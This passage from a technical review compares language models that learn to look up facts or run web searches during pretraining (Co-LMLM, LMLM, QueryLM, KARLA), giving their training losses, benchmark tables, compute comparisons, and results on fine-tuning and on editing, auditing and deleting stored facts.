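To train this search, the researchers paired every fact span with a question. For the sentence "The tunnel opened in 1932", the span might be "1932" and the question "When did the tunnel open?" Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, and two small models trained on its output annotated the rest. The researchers also reworded the answers so Co-LMLM would learn to use facts whose wording differs from the text.

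Training combines two losses. One is next-token prediction with a mask:

L_NTP = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over positions t outside M

M contains the inserted facts and their closing markers. The opening marker stays in the loss because the model has to learn when to look something up.

The other is a contrastive loss, much like the one that trains DPR. For fact i, let fᵢ be the model's vector at the opening marker and qᵢ its vector at the end of the matching question, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of B pairs,

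L_CL = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ log (exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ)) + log (exp(qᵢ · fᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(qᵢ · fₖ / τ)) ]

The left-hand term compares each fact with all the questions in the batch, and the right-hand term compares each question with all the facts. As with DPR, the loss falls as the scores of matching pairs rise relative to the others. The total loss is L_NTP + 0.25 × L_CL.

The constant τ is 0.07, so small differences between dot products have a large effect on the loss. Suppose a fact has a dot product of 0.90 with its own question and 0.85 with the only other question in the batch. The left-hand ratio is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05 / 0.07)) = 0.67, and the loss is 0.40. If the other dot product falls to 0.60, the ratio is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01.

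After training, the researchers ran the model over the corpus and stored its vector at every fact marker as a key, with the original words as the value. A variant trained on the same annotated text, but with written questions as queries, scored 15.4% on TriviaQA and 7.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 36.9% and 21.7% for Co-LMLM. The variant also took 13 times as long to form a query.

The table compares Co-LMLM with ordinary models of the same design. The models in the last column trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web text as well as Wikipedia.

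| Benchmark | 135M | 360M | 360M, with web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +22.0 (6.4 → 28.4) | +23.9 (7.5 → 31.4) | +18.3 (18.6 → 36.9) |
| PopQA, rare subjects | +32.1 (15.2 → 47.3) | +30.3 (16.2 → 46.5) | +31.7 (18.9 → 50.6) |
| SimpleQA | +18.1 (0.1 → 18.2) | +20.9 (0.3 → 21.2) | +20.4 (1.3 → 21.7) |
| T-REx | +2.3 (38.2 → 40.5) | +1.1 (46.3 → 47.4) | +4.0 (50.5 → 54.5) |
| FactScore | +24.6 (10.4 → 35.0) | +24.2 (10.0 → 34.2) | +21.4 (11.9 → 33.3) |
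| CommonsenseQA | −0.4 (27.1 → 26.7) | −2.6 (32.0 → 29.4) | +2.3 (46.0 → 48.3) |
| HellaSwag | +0.5 (28.7 → 29.2) | +0.3 (31.6 → 31.9) | −0.4 (47.3 → 46.9) |
| PIQA | +0.1 (55.9 → 56.0) | −2.4 (59.5 → 57.1) | −0.5 (69.4 → 68.9) |
| SIQA | −0.4 (40.6 → 40.2) | −0.9 (41.4 → 40.5) | +1.2 (44.0 → 45.2) |
| ARC Easy | +0.3 (39.8 → 40.1) | −0.3 (44.6 → 44.3) | −2.3 (68.4 → 66.1) |

In T-REx, a model must supply the missing last word of a factual statement. Co-LMLM's gain there is small partly because it often fails to look the fact up. When the researchers forced a lookup before every answer, its scores rose by another 4.8 to 9.3 points.

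### Search calls in ordinary documents

In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) insert web searches into the training text. Their method, Search-Native Pretraining, teaches the model to write queries for a general search engine, so the method needs no database of facts. A search might come between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and "May 1265", or straight after Dante's name, where the results could help with several later facts.

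A large model, GLM-5.2, chose the positions and wrote the queries for 10,000 Wikipedia articles. It could read the whole article when choosing a position, but only the preceding text when writing the query, which made the answer less likely to appear in the query. A smaller Gemma model learned from these examples and then annotated the full corpus. For each query, a BM25 search over 134 million web documents returned a few sentences. The researchers kept a search only if its results shared enough words with the text that followed.

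The loss is again next-token prediction with a mask, this time over the search results:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens except the search results

The researchers call the resulting models QueryLM. They trained one with 360 million parameters on Wikipedia, and others with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion on web text. (The web-text sizes leave out some embedding tables. With these included, the smallest has 842 million parameters and the largest 5.5 billion.)

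Training with cleaner search results did not produce a better model. In a test at 360 million parameters, the researchers replaced the search results with summaries of the training document itself, which always contained the answer. The resulting model's perplexity on new articles was 5.03 with such summaries but 10.07 with real searches. The standard QueryLM, trained on imperfect results, reached 7.78 with real searches and answered more questions correctly.

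Even 7.78 is slightly worse than the 7.57 of an ordinary model with no search and about the same training compute. Co-LMLM, by contrast, lowered perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia from 14.0 to 10.5 at the same size. Its database very probably contained the facts in those articles, and the ordinary model in that comparison had no extra training text to offset the compute used for lookups.

### Factual and general benchmarks

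The next table gives average scores for the three designs. The LMLM figures come from the version that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt and trained under the same conditions as Co-LMLM. For LMLM and Co-LMLM, the factual average covers the five factual benchmarks in the table above, and the general average covers the other five. For QueryLM, the factual average covers eight question-answering sets. The general average for the QueryLM models trained on web text covers eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and LAMBADA. QueryLM's scores were measured before fine-tuning.

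| Model | Factual questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LMLM 135M | +8.5 (14.1 → 22.6) | +1.3 (38.4 → 39.7) |
| LMLM 360M | +7.6 (16.1 → 23.6) | +0.3 (41.8 → 42.1) |
| Co-LMLM 135M | +19.8 (14.1 → 33.9) | +0.1 (38.4 → 38.5) |
| Co-LMLM 360M | +20.1 (16.1 → 36.1) | −1.2 (41.8 → 40.6) |
| Co-LMLM 360M, with web text | +19.2 (20.2 → 39.4) | +0.1 (55.0 → 55.1) |
| QueryLM 360M, Wikipedia | +1.4 (4.3 → 5.7) | −1.4 (35.1 → 33.7) |
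| QueryLM 400M | +17.3 (7.5 → 24.8) | −1.9 (43.8 → 41.9) |
| QueryLM 1.4B | +11.7 (18.6 → 30.3) | −1.1 (51.4 → 50.3) |
| QueryLM 3.3B | +8.1 (23.9 → 32.0) | −2.5 (56.0 → 53.5) |

The split between knowledge-intensive and other tasks that Wang and colleagues described in 2023 reappears here and is much wider. It also has a sounder basis, since answering the factual questions requires specific facts that are not in the prompt. All three groups of researchers use general benchmarks to check that the new training has done no harm. The two later groups include HellaSwag among these benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues classed it as knowledge-intensive.

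However, the two columns measure different things. Ponkshe and colleagues ran the general benchmarks with search switched off. The general tests of LMLM and Co-LMLM probably involved no lookups either, because such tests usually score fixed answers without having the model write anything. The right-hand column therefore shows how the new training affected the weights. It does not test the missing-fact hypothesis, which is about whether retrieved text would help with benchmarks such as HellaSwag or PIQA.

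General scores hardly rose, though they should have if moving facts out of the weights freed capacity for other skills, as Engram's lookup table seems to do. On HellaSwag, QueryLM lost 2.4, 2.2 and 3.3 points at the three web-text sizes, all more than sampling error would explain. Its losses probably come from its training budget, because search queries and results took up more than a third of the tokens it processed. A 3.3-billion-parameter version with only two searches per document, which left more room for ordinary text, averaged 55.9%, almost the same as the ordinary model's 56.0%.

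### Equal computation

The studies differ in how fairly they compare their models with the ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues trained both models for eight passes over the same articles, but the lookups made the LMLM's text longer, and they acknowledge the extra computation. Feldman and colleagues matched the number of steps, batch size and sequence length, but Co-LMLM also had to process the questions, so it probably used more computation.

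Ponkshe and colleagues matched computation directly by training their ordinary models on about 56% more document text, to make up for the tokens QueryLM used for searches. On Wikipedia, the ordinary model made eight passes over the articles and QueryLM made four. This is the strictest of the three comparisons, and QueryLM still did better on factual questions.

The matching does not count the compute used for annotation. Judging by its name, the Gemma annotator uses about 4 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, one pass over the 400-million-parameter model's 6.8 billion document tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than the 3 × 10¹⁹ used to train the model. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, annotation adds only about a fifth to the training compute, and several models can share the same annotated text.

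### Equal access to search

Most of the reported gains for LMLM and Co-LMLM come from comparing a model that can look facts up with one that cannot. The same is true of some comparisons with larger models. Co-LMLM's 21.7% on SimpleQA is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard, but that leaderboard tests models without search. QueryLM, with 400 million parameters, averaged 24.8% with web search, while SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 23.6% without it. These results show that lookup helps, but they provide little evidence about whether pretraining is the best time to teach it.

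Feldman and colleagues also ran a fairer test with four Wikipedia passages in the prompt. All models in this table have 360 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia and web text.

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 22.3 |
| Ordinary model with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 | 44.5 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 40.9 |
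| Co-LMLM with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 | 53.7 |

The ordinary model with passages has a higher average than Co-LMLM with only its database. This difference comes from T-REx, whose statements are taken from Wikipedia, so a passage search can find the exact sentence. Co-LMLM is well ahead on PopQA and SimpleQA, whose questions concern obscure facts, but behind on TriviaQA. Co-LMLM with both sources does best of all, so the passages lack much of what its database supplies. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the two methods are complementary, and the figures support this.

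In the QueryLM comparison, the ordinary models received the same search results as QueryLM but had never trained on text in that format. A second set of results, with one search per question, shows how much each kind of model gained from the web. Both 400-million-parameter models in this second set had about ten times the usual training.

| Parameters | Ordinary model, without and with search | QueryLM, without and with search |
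|---|---|---|
| 400M | +3.0 (11.5 → 14.5) | +15.8 (10.9 → 26.7) |
| 1.4B | +3.4 (15.2 → 18.6) | +16.8 (13.5 → 30.3) |
| 3.3B | +7.2 (16.7 → 23.9) | +17.4 (14.6 → 32.0) |

QueryLM gained about the same from search at every size. Its lead over ordinary models shrinks with size because ordinary models get better at using pasted text as they grow, not because larger models need fewer facts. When the search covered only Wikipedia, all three ordinary models did worse than they did without search.

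The new designs perform similarly when they search the same sources. QueryLM averaged 19.8% and Co-LMLM 19.1% on the eight question sets. On Wikipedia alone, the original LMLM was slightly ahead of QueryLM, at 6.9% to 5.7%, mostly because of PopQA, whose questions come from a database with the same structure as LMLM's own.

### Whether fine-tuning closes the gap

An ordinary model could also learn to search after pretraining. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this with two kinds of fine-tuning: a typical chat-model recipe that included some searches, and one with a much larger share of searches. In each pair, QueryLM and the ordinary model received the same fine-tuning. The table cells show QueryLM's lead on the eight question sets.

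| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Typical fine-tuning | Search-heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | +17.3 (7.5 → 24.8) | +5.7 (16.5 → 22.2) | +3.8 (22.4 → 26.2) |
| 1.4B | +11.7 (18.6 → 30.3) | +7.4 (20.4 → 27.8) | +2.9 (33.1 → 36.0) |
| 3.3B | +8.1 (23.9 → 32.0) | +6.2 (27.5 → 33.7) | +2.5 (36.9 → 39.4) |

The search-heavy mixture contains only 35 million tokens, less than 0.05% of what the largest models processed in pretraining, but it removed more than two-thirds of the lead at every size. The scoring also changed from checking whether the output contains the answer to using another model to judge the output, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

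Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not fully recover the benefit of learning to search in pretraining. This is well supported for small models. In the 360-million-parameter pair trained on Wikipedia, QueryLM still led the ordinary model by 12.1 points after search-heavy fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker at 3.3 billion parameters. With one web search per question and the simpler scoring method, the ordinary model scored 36.8% and QueryLM 36.9%. When a stronger model wrote the queries for both, the ordinary model scored higher.

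Some of QueryLM's remaining lead comes from questions that need two facts. On these, a second search added 1.5 points to the largest QueryLM's score and 0.2 to the ordinary model's. QueryLM may have learned in pretraining to base one search on the results of another, since its training documents often contain several searches.

Fine-tuning can also teach an existing model to make structured lookups. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to query a database of facts, again masking the replies. On text generated from a general-knowledge database, average perplexity was 5.89, compared with 7.03 after ordinary fine-tuning. It rose to 7.40 when every query failed, so the improvement depended on the replies. Because the test text came from the database, the facts were guaranteed to be in it.

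### Editing, auditing and deleting facts

All these researchers argue that facts in a database are easier to control than facts in weights. An editor can correct an entry without retraining the model, a reader can check which entry the model used, and deleting the entry should leave the model unable to produce the fact.

Deletion has been tested most directly, using TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A model must forget some of these authors, and a statistical test then compares it with a model that never trained on them. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5% of the authors and got a p-value of 0.70 with their 382-million-parameter LMLM. NPO, a method that changes the weights, got 0.14 with a Llama model, but the model's score for general usefulness fell from 0.60 to 0.45.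 Deleting entries did not lower the LMLM's usefulness score, which was already low at 0.43. Feldman and colleagues report similar success with Co-LMLM.

Real facts will be harder to delete than facts about invented authors. Each invented author appears in only a small set of training examples, and GPT-4o had annotated all of them. A famous person's birthplace may appear in thousands of documents, and whenever the annotator misses it, ordinary training can store it in the weights. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, Co-LMLM's annotators missed 19 of 723 facts. Some of the questions they wrote also revealed facts from later in the article.

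Tests with the database switched off suggest that masking reduces memorisation considerably without preventing it. The 382-million-parameter LMLM still completed 38.5% of T-REx statements correctly, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Co-LMLM, trained with web text, scored 9.2% on TriviaQA without its database, about half the ordinary model's 18.6%. On PopQA it scored 17.3%, close to the ordinary model's 18.9%, though models can guess some of those answers.

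QueryLM appears to have moved much less out of its weights. Before fine-tuning, the largest version scored 14.6% without search, only 2.1 points below an ordinary model trained on far more text. After search-heavy fine-tuning, it scored 5.0%. This small amount of extra training is unlikely to have erased the facts, so the model had probably come to depend on searching before answering. The score before fine-tuning therefore suggests that pretraining had not replaced much of the memorisation, although Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the low scores without search as a sign that it had. KARLA has a similar limit, because deleting a database entry does not remove whatever Qwen learned in its original pretraining.

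The best evidence that Co-LMLM's errors can be audited is Feldman and colleagues' own study of them. They could trace 45 wrong answers on PopQA because every retrieved span is readable and linked to a source document. In 32 cases the search returned the wrong fact, in 12 the model never looked up the right thing, and in one it had the right fact but did not use it. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with that title. Nobody could sort an ordinary model's errors this way from its output alone. But when a lookup finds nothing similar enough, Co-LMLM answers from its weights, and that text has no source to check.

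Editing works only if the model follows the edited text over the facts stored in its weights. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this with 1,000 facts from the training documents, using passages altered to support a false value, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Einstein's birth year. They measured log p(true value) − log p(false value), which is negative when the model gives the false value a higher probability. After search-heavy fine-tuning, the false passages brought this difference to −0.93 for the largest QueryLM and −0.57 for the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model followed the passages at least as closely as QueryLM did when they were placed at the start of the ordinary model's input.

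The same tendency to follow a passage also makes a model easier to mislead with a false one. It brought little benefit on FreshQA, a set of 500 questions, some about facts that change over time. After search-heavy fine-tuning, the largest QueryLM answered 25.4% correctly and the ordinary model 24.2%. On questions about fast-changing facts, where an up-to-date source should matter most, they scored 9.8% and 8.3%.
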